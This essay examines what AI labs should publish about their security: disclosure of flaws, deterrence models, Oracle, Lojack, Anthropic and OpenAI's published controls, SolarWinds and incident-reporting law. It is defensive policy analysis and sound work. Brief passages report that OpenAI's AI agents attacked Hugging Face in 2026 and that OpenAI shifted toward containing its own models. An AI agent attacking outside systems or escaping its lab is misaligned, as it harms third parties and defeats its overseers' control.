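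Publishing a weakness reveals it to all attackers at once. Suppose three of ten capable states know about an unrepaired flaw in a lab's network, but none of the 1,000 criminal groups that might use it do. Publishing the flaw raises the number of attackers who know about it from 3 to 1,010. If all ten states already knew, publication would still add 1,000. Therefore, even if states have thoroughly infiltrated the lab, that does not justify publishing a flaw that criminals could use. Symantec's figures on attacks after disclosure show that this concern is realistic.

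Known intrusions are also a poor guide to what attackers have missed. Cases become public when someone gets caught or talks, so they overrepresent clumsy attackers. A list of successful intrusions leaves out failed attempts and material that stayed out of reach, such as the systems that hold the models, which the 2023 intruder did not get to. An absence of reported cases is no better as evidence, since outsiders would see nothing whether a foreign service had copied everything or failed. The number of reported cases therefore can't establish whether labs are thoroughly infiltrated.

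### Checking each piece of information by route and cost

The argument is right about some information and wrong about the rest, so a lab should apply it one item at a time.

1. Describe the item narrowly. "Our security" is too broad, while "the cause of last year's break-in, which we have repaired" is about right.
2. List the routes by which a state, a criminal and a citizen could each learn it today. A state might recruit an employee, hire a former one or break in. A criminal might search the network or buy stolen data. A citizen can read what the lab publishes, follow a court case or hope that a journalist finds a source.
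3. Estimate what each route costs in money, time and risk of arrest.
4. Ask how much publication would lower each cost, and what each reader could then do with the information.

The Twitter case gives a rough price for the first route. If the prosecutors were right, one employee's help cost about $300,000 and a watch, which is trivial for a state, a serious investment for most criminals, and not an option for an ordinary citizen. AI researchers earn far more than most Twitter staff did in 2015, so the price at a lab is probably higher, but it would still be small compared with the value of the secrets.

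The entries below are judgements about a typical large lab.

| Information | Cheapest route for a state | Cheapest route for a criminal | Route for a citizen | Main effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the lab expects to stop | Any employee | A reasonable guess | The lab's own publications | Shields the lab from criticism |
| A break-in whose cause the lab has repaired | Any employee who attended the briefing | Contact with the intruder | A leak or a court case | Shields the lab from criticism |
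| Staff warnings that name no specific flaw | A talkative current or former employee | The same, with little to gain | A journalist, perhaps years later | Shields the lab from criticism |
| The current network layout | A recruited engineer | A long search that may set off alarms | None, and little use for it | Slows criminals and some states |
| A flaw the lab has not repaired | A recruit on the right team, or its own search | Its own search | None, and no way to repair it | Protects the lab until the repair |

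A lab has no good security reason to withhold information that a state can easily learn, that criminals could do little with, and that citizens have no reliable way to find out. If the information would help criminals a lot, the lab should keep it from the public even if it suspects that a state already has it, but it can still tell an auditor or a regulator.

The estimates in the state column are the least reliable. A lab can overstate how hard it is for a state to get the information in order to justify silence, or it can assume that states already know everything and use that as an excuse to protect nothing. Someone outside the security team should check the column against records of who can actually open the document. For the Slack channels in 2023, that check would have shown that every employee had access.

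By this procedure, secrecy about the May 2023 intrusion at OpenAI fairly clearly hid more from the public than from state attackers. A state could have heard about the intrusion from anyone at the all-staff meeting, and a criminal could have done little with the news once OpenAI had closed the way in. The public could not learn of it until someone leaked it. If OpenAI had fixed the cause by then, a short public notice describing what the intruder reached, but not how, would have given attackers almost no help.

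## Whether announcing strong security deters attackers or draws them

The overall strength of its security is the one kind of security information that a lab may want attackers to have. A criminal group that learns how well a lab protects its weights may choose another target. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the attacker holds back when an attempt looks likely to fail, even if no one threatens punishment. But a claim of strong security can provoke people to test it, or suggest that the lab has something worth stealing.

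### The attacker's calculation

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, wrote out the choice facing a car thief, and the same sum describes someone who is thinking of breaking into a lab. The attacker goes ahead if

p × V − (1 − p) × J − C

is above zero. Here p is the chance of success, V is what the stolen goods are worth to the attacker, J is the loss from getting caught, and C is the cost of trying, which the attacker pays either way.

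Suppose a criminal group values a set of model weights at $50 million and would lose $5 million if an attack failed. An attempt costs $2 million, and the group has the resources for only one. An attack would succeed 5% of the time against Lab A and 35% of the time against Lab B, but the group knows only that the average success rate across labs is 20%. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Estimated chance at Lab A | Estimated chance at Lab B | Expected gain at Lab A | Expected gain at Lab B |
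|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab announces anything | 20% | 20% | $4 million | $4 million |
| Lab A announces its defences and the group believes it | 5% | 35% | −$4.25 million | $12.25 million |
| Lab B then improves and announces too | 5% | 10% | −$4.25 million | −$1.5 million |

Before Lab A's announcement, the group picks a lab at random, and the chance that somebody's weights get stolen is 20%. Afterward the group attacks Lab B, which protects Lab A but raises the chance of a theft to 35%, although neither lab's defences have changed. The public gains only if Lab B reacts by improving its security. If Lab B cuts the chance that an attack on it succeeds to below about 13%, the group can't profit from attacking either lab.

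Theoretical work on information security supports the first half of this account. Cremonini and Nizovtsev modelled attackers who want money in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (2009). They found that these attackers turn to less protected targets, so well-protected targets can deter them by signalling their security. Their earlier paper, *Role of Signaling in Information Warfare* (2007), concluded that defenders on the whole are better off when they can signal. That conclusion fits the last row of the table better than the middle one.

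Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, also found that a defender should prefer to let the attacker see how she has allocated her resources. But her defender guards a collection of locations and bears the loss wherever the attacker goes, whereas one AI lab does not bear another's losses.

A state may not be deterred at all. If it values the same weights at $2 billion, attacking Lab A has an expected gain of about $93 million even at a 5% chance of success. Lab A would have to cut that chance below roughly 0.35% to make the attack unprofitable. A state with enough staff can also attack both labs, since both attacks are worth making. Deterrence by denial therefore works mainly against criminals and opportunists.

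### Which announcements attackers believe

A lab with weak security would gain as much from being thought secure as a lab with strong security. If both declare that they take security very seriously, an attacker learns nothing about which is stronger. An announcement helps the attacker tell them apart only if a weak lab would lose more by making it than it would gain from the reputation, while a strong lab would lose less than it would gain.

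Suppose it is worth $10 million to either of two labs for attackers to believe its security is strong, and a respected outside firm charges $1 million to attempt a break-in and publish the result. Lab A pays and passes. Lab B would first have to spend $30 million on repairs, so it stays quiet, and attackers can tell which lab is more secure. If Lab B did make the repairs, its claim to strong security would be true. Once the strongest labs have taken the test, attackers will assume the others have weak security, which gives labs with middling security a reason to take it too.

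Legal liability works similarly, because only a lab that has made a false claim needs to fear that a court or regulator will find out.

Labs currently have few convincing ways to signal strong security. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, argues that a company cannot simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to. This gives each company reason to suspect its competitors of cutting corners. Attackers also have trouble verifying a lab's security, so a lab with strong security may gain little deterrence from merely claiming it.

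### When hiding or bluffing pays

If attackers cannot check a lab's claims about its security, a weak lab may be tempted to bluff, and a strong one may wonder whether to say anything. In a one-period model, Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier found that a defender with no private information always does at least as well by telling the truth as by keeping quiet. In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (2010), Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz then studied defenders who know something about themselves that the attacker does not.

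In their examples, a defender buys either short-term protection, such as patrols, or long-term protection. She can then tell the attacker truthfully which she bought at no cost, say nothing at a cost of 1, or lie at a cost of 2. A successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker. In one example, 90% of defenders are weak and the other 10% are strong, meaning they get twice as much protection from their patrols. An attack succeeds a third of the time against weak defenders and a fifth of the time against strong ones, so before the attacker's costs it is worth an average of 6.7 against a weak defender and 4 against a strong one.

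If an attack costs 2, the attacker goes after every defender regardless of what they announce, and if it costs 8, he goes after none. In both cases all defenders tell the truth, since hiding would gain them nothing. Announcements matter only at costs between these. At a cost of 6, weak defenders are worth attacking and strong ones are not. Strong defenders then stay silent to set themselves apart, while weak defenders disclose their weakness two thirds of the time and stay silent otherwise. The attacker attacks everyone who discloses and 85% of those who stay silent.

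Strong defenders stay quiet in this model because a truthful defender can reveal only what kind of protection she bought. Strong and weak defenders both bought patrols, so announcing them does not show whose patrols are any good. Labs have the same problem when they list their controls, because a weak lab can also say that two people must approve access to the weights. But a lab should not conclude from the model that silence looks strong. Silence works there because it requires a sacrifice, and for a real company it usually requires less sacrifice than any other option.

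Lying helped the defender in examples where defenders differed in what protection cost them. A defender who found patrols expensive bought long-term protection, falsely claimed to have patrols, and deterred the attacker. The bluff lasted one period if the attacker could see the previous period's defences, and could last longer if he never saw them. Labs have large staffs and people leave, so a lab's bluff would probably be short-lived.

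Zhuang and colleagues admit that secrecy and deception were rarer in their results than in real life. They suspect this is partly because the players in their model are perfectly rational. They also leave it to later work to study how a defender may lose credibility once someone catches her lying.

### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

In late 2001 Oracle began advertising its database and server software as "Unbreakable". ITWeb's *Unbreakable Oracle* quotes a marketing director promising that customers' data "will not be compromised" and citing 14 independent security evaluations. People now commonly cite the campaign as a warning against boasting.

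The usual evidence that announcing strong security draws attackers comes from Oracle. Seven weeks into its "Unbreakable" campaign, its chief marketing officer said that attacks on the company's website had risen from about 3,000 a week to 30,000, according to The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*. Two years later Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, described the same jump as one in port scans, from 2,000 to 30,000 a week, as Chapman (2003) reported in *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*. A port scan is an automated check of which services a computer offers to the internet, which is much less serious than a break-in. CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?* reports that, by Oracle's account, none of the attempts succeeded.

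Another weakness is that the figures came from Oracle, whose marketing chief was also calling the campaign its most successful ever. Nobody seems to have compared them with figures for similar companies in the same weeks. That comparison matters because the marketing chief said most attackers were looking for flaws in Windows NT, and Oracle's site ran on Unix. People who had taken up a challenge to break Oracle's software would presumably have found that out, but automated programs would have tried the Windows flaws anyway. Nimda, a worm that had been spreading since September 2001, probed web servers everywhere for flaws in Microsoft's software and may account for part of the rise.

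The boast did draw criticism from experts. The Register (2002) quoted Tim Mullen, a security columnist who had just publicised a batch of flaws in Oracle's products, and David Dittrich, a university security engineer. Dittrich thought the slogan gave customers a false sense of security and would have preferred Oracle to boast about its programmers or its auditing process. The research firm Giga reported three vulnerabilities in the database, and one of its analysts warned companies against issuing public security challenges. None of this shows that the slogan made anyone look harder for flaws. If it did, Oracle got some of the benefit of a bug bounty, because it could fix the flaws that were published.

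The campaign is fairly good evidence that promising absolute security invites people to disprove it, but weak evidence that boasts attract dangerous attackers. Davidson later conceded that absolute security was impossible. A claim to stop a specific class of attacker is harder to disprove with a single flaw.

### Signs of something worth stealing

A security announcement can also change V, the attacker's estimate of the prize. In the example, Lab A's announcement lowered the criminal group's estimate of its chances to 5%, which made an attack unprofitable. Suppose the announcement also says that the new measures protect a model far more capable than any before it, and the group now values the weights at $200 million. The expected gain becomes $3.25 million, and the group attacks. The announcement backfires if it leads the group to value the weights at more than $135 million.

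Zhuang and colleagues found a related effect when defenders differed in how much they had to lose. When attacks were moderately costly, the defender with the less valuable target paid to keep her defenses secret. This distinguished her from the defender with the more valuable target, and the attacker did not attack her in the second period.

AI labs can hardly announce stronger security without hinting at their progress, because their safety policies tie security to capability. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends a security level for each of several capability thresholds, so anyone who learns that it has moved up a level can infer that a threshold is close. This matters little for a model already on sale, because the lab advertises its abilities anyway. For an unreleased model, a lab can reveal less by announcing security upgrades on a fixed schedule unconnected to any particular model.

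### Hidden trackers and visible devices

The best measurements of how thieves respond to protection come from cars. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that police can activate after a theft, and no sticker shows which cars have it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, asked whether it also protected other people's cars. Lojack had reached 12 American markets at different times, so they could compare theft rates across cities and years. Their data covered 1981 to 1994 in 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, according to *Lojack*, a set of university teaching slides on the study.

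Car theft fell sharply in central cities that had Lojack, while rates of other crimes barely changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that car thefts fell 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after Lojack was introduced. These are total declines, and crime was changing quickly for many reasons at the time. The study estimates that three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year.

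That is a large effect for a device that only about 2% of cars had five years after it arrived. According to the slides, it came from the risk to workshops that strip stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars carry a tracker, a workshop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.97^50), and police can follow the tracker to the workshop. Thieves could not tell which cars had trackers, so owners without Lojack benefited too. The owners who paid for it got less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people bought it.

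Visible anti-theft devices, by contrast, are thought to push thieves toward other targets. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures* (2005) quotes the Yale professor Barry Nalebuff as saying that a lock clamped across the steering wheel "just shifts it to the next person". This is an argument rather than a measurement, but a natural experiment in Mexico allows a rough test of it.

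From 2001 Ford fitted Lojack free in certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers publicised which ones, so thieves there knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars before and after the change. He did not use the other states as a comparison group because thieves might have moved there. Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same Ford models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack, so roughly 18% of the averted thefts were displaced rather than prevented. His 2008 draft estimated that more than half were displaced, which suggests that the figure is sensitive to method.

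He found no clear shift to other car models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular car. Similarly, an attacker who wants one specific AI model might look for a less protected copy, for instance at a cloud company that runs the model for customers. A lab that announces strong security should therefore check that the claim also holds for its partners.

Several labs could apply the idea behind hidden car trackers by stating that some of them keep decoy copies of weights, without saying which labs do. An attacker would then have to worry about every lab. But a foreign intelligence officer working from home has much less reason to fear arrest than a car thief does. An attacker can also study each of the handful of frontier labs, while a thief can't study every car in a city.

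### Statements that name their own limits

Some announcements admit what a lab's security does not cover. Anthropic's excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company. AI Lab Watch quotes further exclusions, since rewritten, for some well-resourced non-state groups and for insiders who can request access to systems that handle the weights. A reader might reasonably worry that these admissions show attackers where to focus.

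The admission probably changes very little for states. Suppose it raises a state's estimate of its chances from 30% to 40%. If the target is worth $2 billion, the expected gain rises from about $595 million to $795 million, and the state would have attacked in either case. The same holds for cheap attacks in Zhuang and colleagues' model, where honesty did not hurt the defender. The admission might still affect which lab a state tries first, if rivals with similar defences say nothing. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's framework did not specify which attackers its standard was meant to stop.

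The exclusion for insiders is more delicate because it could affect criminals, whose decision whether to attack is more easily swayed. AI Lab Watch argues that a lab vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, since plenty of attackers can take over an employee's account. A criminal group could therefore take the exclusion as a reason to target staff. But RAND had already publicly identified insiders as among the biggest risks, so a general exclusion gives attackers little new information, though a list of the job titles or systems it covers would give them a good deal more.

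The admission has that small drawback, but it benefits customers and regulators. It may also make the rest of the claim more believable, although a lab with weak security could copy the sentence.

### How little is known about AI labs

None of these studies observed attackers choosing between AI labs. The evidence consists of models with invented payoffs, data on car thefts, and one company's count of scans from 2001. The known cases at labs do not help much either. Linwei Ding and the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI were both insiders, so neither was comparing security claims from outside. The intruder who got into OpenAI's messaging system did so in early 2023, before the large labs had published security standards like today's.

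The labs could collect better evidence. Each could count attempted intrusions in the months before and after it announces a new standard, and compare the change with that at a lab that announced nothing in the same period. To avoid Oracle's mistake, they would have to separate automated scans from attempts by people who had plainly studied the company. Even then, the count would miss attackers who went unnoticed and those who read the announcement and never tried.

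## Publishing the design of a lab's own defences

Outsiders can learn little from a bare claim of strong security, so some labs also describe the controls behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most. Several of their documents mix existing controls with planned ones, and a hurried reader can easily confuse the two.

### What the labs have published

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model should be under "two-party control". Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason and get it for a limited time. Anthropic said that even young labs without a large company's resources could do this, and that it was still "in the process of implementing" its own advice. *Security controls including securing model weights*, Anthropic's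 answer to a UK government question, is four sentences long and refers readers back to *Frontier Model Security*.

OpenAI published two posts in 2024. One, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, from May, proposes six measures for the future. Among them are AI chips that can prove their identity, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach a chip belonging to an authorised company. OpenAI wrote that ordinary methods fall short because model weights have to be online to be useful, whereas the master keys behind secure websites can be kept permanently offline. It also admitted that the chip technology was immature and its success "far from given".

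The June post, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), describes controls that already existed. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held sensitive weights, and the permission expired after a set time. Data could leave the research environment only for approved destinations. OpenAI named its cloud provider, much of the software it ran there, and an internal tool that used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest permission that would meet a researcher's need. It said it was deliberately withholding details of how it detects intruders. Swire's point about hidden cameras supports that choice. But the "Threat Model" section lists only what OpenAI wanted to protect, not the attackers it expected to stop.

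An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists 17 security measures for the ASL-3 standard. They include decoy copies of model weights and regular sweeps of its offices for hidden surveillance equipment. Two years later, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a conference room. Anthropic called the list non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place, but did not say which.

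Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the fullest of these accounts. The company released it with Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the ASL-3 standard. It reported more than 100 new controls and described four in some detail. The first requires an employee who needs the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a set time. The second limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a low enough limit would make stealing them very slow. Anthropic called its limits preliminary, and reported that setting them had also helped by forcing it to find out where its data was flowing. The other two controls block unapproved programs on staff devices and require extra review of changes to sensitive code. Anthropic also reported that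 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, within the 5–10% that its standard anticipated.

Google has published less about how it guards its own models. According to AI Lab Watch, the Google DeepMind framework recommends protection roughly equal to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 as models become more capable, with SL4 for when AI research involves almost no humans. The framework gives no details of the controls. Google has written more about protecting software from tampering, which is a different problem from model theft. Its *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* includes a chapter on the company's own approach.

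In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI moved to shorter, more frequent statements. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports and a redacted roadmap of its security and safety goals. The first report, *Risk Report*, devotes about one of its more than 100 pages to notable security controls. OpenAI also changed its subject. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The security section of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, is mostly about keeping the company's own models from getting out. In October OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

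| Document | Do the controls exist? | Which attackers? | What the company left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Some do | Only "highly resourced" ones in general | Which systems already complied |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Mostly proposals | Sophisticated groups with strategic aims | Dates |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Yes | None named | Detection methods, test results, how many exceptions it allowed |
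| Anthropic, October 2024 | Many do | None named | Which ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes, some in early form | Those it should stop and those it may not | The data limits, how many people can request weights, how many exceptions remained |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | For some work, while the rest stays paused | Mainly its own models | How much work already met the new rules |

### What other labs, critics and staff do with a description

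OpenAI hoped its June 2024 post would help other labs secure their systems, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the short version of the 2025 report, expresses the same hope. Nobody has measured whether other labs copied anything. Both companies describe requiring approval from several people and granting access that expires, but they could have adopted these practices independently, since Anthropic noted in 2023 that big technology companies already used them. The limit on outgoing data is a better candidate for copying because Anthropic considered it more experimental than its other protections. Labs can also learn from the report that searching for every outgoing flow of data is useful even before the limit is tight enough to stop a thief.

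Anthropic has published its security commitments in wording exact enough for critics to notice changes. Its first policy, in September 2023, promised that ASL-3 would include some defence against state-level attackers. By 2025 the standard excluded states that target Anthropic specifically. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025, shortly before activating the standard, the company extended that exclusion to any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

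Anthropic called this a minor revision. AI Lab Watch presumed that the company changed the standard because it was about to miss the old one. Outsiders can't tell which is right, but they could raise the question only because the text was published. The change also affects how to read the description of two-party control, which is aimed largely at people who can request access to the weights. The standard does not cover theft by those people. Two-party control probably still makes such theft harder, but Anthropic does not vouch for its effectiveness against them. Some readers asked whether the excluded group also includes senior people at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. The 2025 report partly answers this by requiring those companies to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders.

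Employees can check a lab's published description of its defences against what they see at work. If the lab says that access to model weights requires approval, a researcher who fetches them without it knows the description is wrong. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its safety policy, and in March 2026 the company published a revised procedure with more channels and a way to ask informally before reporting. Reporting helps only if the description is specific enough for employees to tell when it is false. A statement such as "We take insider risk seriously" is too vague to check. Customers can have a description written into their contracts, which gives them a remedy if it is false.

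### California's case for openness

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the broadest official argument for publishing. Bommasani, Singer and other academics wrote it after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked them for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. They found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety and security practices among the areas where the public lacks information, alongside the sources of training data, testing before release and effects after it.

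They proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to standards that policymakers set and independent parties check it. They based this on the history of consumer products and energy, where they found that rules built on industry expertise worked well when outsiders could verify the claims. For the same reason, they recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators legal safe harbour. They took no position on any particular bill.

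The comparison with consumer products is weaker for security than for most of the report's subjects, because publishing a network's defences may help someone get past them, whereas publishing a car's crash-test results does not help anyone cause a crash. The comparison does fit test results and audit conclusions, from which the public can learn how well a protection works without learning how it is built.

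A California law signed in September 2025 partly deals with this difficulty. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. They may redact details for security reasons, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. A state investigator may therefore be able to see the redacted details later.

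### Designs that belong to no lab

A design can also be public without describing any particular company. Examples include RAND's lists of controls and the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force. Security staff from competing labs can contribute to such a standard without revealing how their own networks are arranged, and specialists can criticise the draft without anyone's permission. When they find a mistake, every lab that planned to follow the standard benefits.

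Attackers can read the draft too. They learn what a well-defended lab might look like in a few years, but not which labs have built those defences, where the controls are or which parts are unfinished. This makes the draft much less useful to them than a description of a specific lab's network.

A shared design also makes a lab's own statement shorter and easier to compare. A lab could list which of the standard's controls it meets, which it meets in part and which it has not started, instead of describing its defences in its own vocabulary. It may want to group the controls, since a precise list of the missing ones would reveal its weaknesses. The draft alone does not commit anyone to follow it, including a lab whose head of security helped to write it, so that contribution is not evidence about the lab's defences.

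### Detail without accountability

AI Lab Watch argued that the security plans in the labs' safety policies are too vague to hold the labs to and stop at about SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful models. It found OpenAI's "High" standard so general that an outsider could hardly tell whether the company met it, and guessed that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better. It saw no mechanism for transparency or accountability in Google DeepMind's framework. Anthropic wrote that its future ASL-4 standard would protect weights from state-level attackers, but AI Lab Watch considered this barely better than "trust us" because it came without a plan.

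The charge of vagueness is largely right, although labs have published detailed descriptions of their defences, mostly in documents that don't bind them. OpenAI offered its June 2024 post as a "current snapshot", and Anthropic's list of 17 measures was explicitly non-binding. The policies meant to constrain the companies use broader language. An employee or critic can therefore show that a lab has departed from a blog post, but this has no consequences, and they can rarely show that it has broken its policy.

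Accountability also stays mostly inside the companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic has gone slightly further. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

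Anthropic's roadmap sets goals that the public can check over time, and the company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company marked one goal, on testing its safeguards against misuse, as completed in October 2026, almost three months before the target date. But Anthropic decides when a goal is complete, and some goals are easy to complete. For example, it achieved the goal of launching ambitious research projects by choosing two and starting work. Zvi objected that the roadmap contains "public goals" and not "commitments", but also found some good details in a mostly very general document.

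The labs can answer the charge that they promise too little by pointing to their competitors. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if every relevant company adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them, provided that it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. AI Lab Watch accepts part of this argument, since a company that adopted SL5 alone would slow down and fall behind. It proposes that each lab state what level of security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, then say openly when it falls short and call for coordination. Such a statement would tell an attacker very little beyond what the labs' published policies already reveal, so security is a weak reason to refuse.

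OpenAI's posts also show that describing a defence proves little about how much it covers. In 2024 the company wrote that its research environment allowed traffic only to approved destinations. In August 2026 it wrote that it had added controls to isolate higher-risk work from the internet, designed so that no single failure would let anything out. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI had mentioned in 2024 that it sometimes allowed exceptions, and the two posts may describe different systems. But someone who relied on the first post could not have known how much protection was still missing.

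### The SolarWinds security statement

A false description of its defences can be worse for a company than no description. In December 2020 SolarWinds, an American seller of network management software, disclosed that attackers had tampered with its updates and reached some of its customers. The US government attributed the operation to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors.

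The case depended partly on the "Security Statement", a page on SolarWinds's website that told customers, among other things, that the company restricted each employee's access to what the job required and enforced strong passwords. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations in which SolarWinds staff described serious weaknesses in its security.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their praise of the company's security was too general for an investor to rely on. He also rejected the claims about how SolarWinds had reported the attack. But he let the fraud claim over the Security Statement go ahead, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was misleading about access and passwords. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same claims,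 so no trial decided whether the statement was false. The SEC said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. Shareholders had separately settled a lawsuit with the company for $26 million.

Cautious lawyers may conclude from the ruling that a lab should publish only vague boasts, since only the specific statements were legally risky. But slogans are useless to customers and give critics nothing to examine. Labs would do better to publish specific statements and keep them accurate. Someone who knows how the control works in practice should check each sentence, and the page should be dated so that readers can tell how old the description is. Anthropic's 2025 report does some of this by calling its data limits preliminary and stating that it had not achieved "total assurance". The accuracy of such statements will soon matter more to Anthropic, which has confidentially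 submitted a draft registration to the SEC, a step towards selling shares to the public.

### What each kind of detail is worth to an attacker

Naming a type of control, such as approval by two people, reveals almost nothing. RAND and several labs have already described two-person approval, and an attacker who targets a large lab will expect it.

Product names are more useful to an attacker, who can study the software in private and try newly announced flaws in it. OpenAI accepted this drawback when it named products in its June 2024 post. The drawback was probably small, because many engineers already knew the names and companies often reveal the same information in job advertisements. But the names also did little to help readers judge OpenAI's security, so the post would have lost little without them.

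Settings and thresholds are much more useful to an intruder, who can use them to avoid attention. A list of exceptions is the most useful, because it shows where a control does not apply. Anthropic's report is an example of a reasonable limit on disclosure. It acknowledges that exceptions existed and that the company was reducing them, but does not name any.

### One control at three levels of detail

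In this invented example, a lab keeps its largest model, a file of 2,000 gigabytes, on research servers that can send out at most 5 gigabytes a day. Copying the whole file out at that rate would take 400 days. An alarm goes off well before outgoing data reaches the limit. The limit and alarm still do not cover two old backup systems.

An intruder who knows nothing about the limit would need 300 hours inside the network to understand it, with a 0.5% chance of detection each hour. The chance of going undetected for that long is 0.995^300, or about 22%. The table shows how that chance changes as the lab publishes more.

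| Level | What the lab publishes | Hours the intruder still needs | Chance of staying unnoticed | What an outside expert can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "We limit the data that can leave the servers holding our weights." | 295 | 23% | The lab has thought of the problem |
| Intermediate | "At the highest rate we allow, copying out our largest model would take more than a year. Two people outside the research teams must approve any increase. An outside firm tested the limit in March. The limit does not yet apply to some older systems, which we expect to move by June." | 280 | 25% | Whether the limit is strict enough to matter, who could loosen it and what remains to be done |
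| Full | The exact limit, the alarm threshold, the software and its settings, and the names of the two backup systems | 50 | 78% | A little more, but the expert still has no permission to test it |

The lab should publish the intermediate version. It raises the intruder's chances by about three percentage points, and it is the first version that a lab with weak defences could not truthfully copy. The full version more than triples those chances and adds little for honest readers. The lab can share the extra details in confidence with invited testers and auditors.

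The intermediate version works because it gives the effect of the limit but not the setting. Someone who knows the file's size can work out that the limit is below about 5.5 gigabytes a day, but learns nothing about the alarm. The lab can also change the alarm threshold in minutes, so the threshold passes the replaceability test and is worth keeping secret.

The sentence about older systems is the hardest to publish, because attackers would learn from it that a gap exists. But if the lab left it out, the claim that a theft would take more than a year would be false for any weights on the two backup systems, and the lab's own staff would know it. If the lab thinks the admission is too risky, it should move the backups first and publish the whole description in June.

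## Reporting security incidents

A lab can decide what to publish about its defences, but when they fail, the law may require it to report the incident. The United States and the European Union now have several such laws, which differ in what counts as an incident, when it must be reported and to whom. Only some of the reports become public. Legislators designed most of these laws for stolen customer records or interrupted services, so the laws deal poorly with the theft of model weights.

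### The American securities rule

Under a rule the SEC adopted in July 2023, a company whose shares trade in the United States must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The notice covers the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business.

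The SEC's first draft, from March 2022, would also have required companies to disclose whether the incident was still going on, whether the intruder had taken data, and whether they had repaired the cause. Many firms objected that this would show attackers how much the victim knew and which weaknesses were still open. The SEC dropped those items and added an instruction that a company need not give technical details of its systems, its vulnerabilities or its planned response if those details would hamper the repair. Investors therefore learn that something serious has happened, but usually not how it happened.

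The US Attorney General can postpone a notice that would endanger national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, with an extension of up to 30 more and, in extraordinary cases, a further 60. Any longer delay would need the SEC's approval. AT&T learned in April 2024 that someone had copied call records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T told the public in July.

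Materiality is the weak point of the rule for AI labs. *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, requires a company facing uncertain losses to weigh their probability and size in light of its activities as a whole. Suppose a theft of weights has a 10% chance of costing a lab $30 billion in lost business, an expected loss of $3 billion. That is 15% of the value of a lab worth $20 billion, which hardly anyone would call immaterial. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, it is under 0.3%. The SEC tells companies to consider damage to reputation and customer relationships as well as money, so the larger company could not call the theft immaterial based on that percentage alone. But it would have an argument for not disclosing the theft that the smaller lab lacks, even though the danger to the public is the same.

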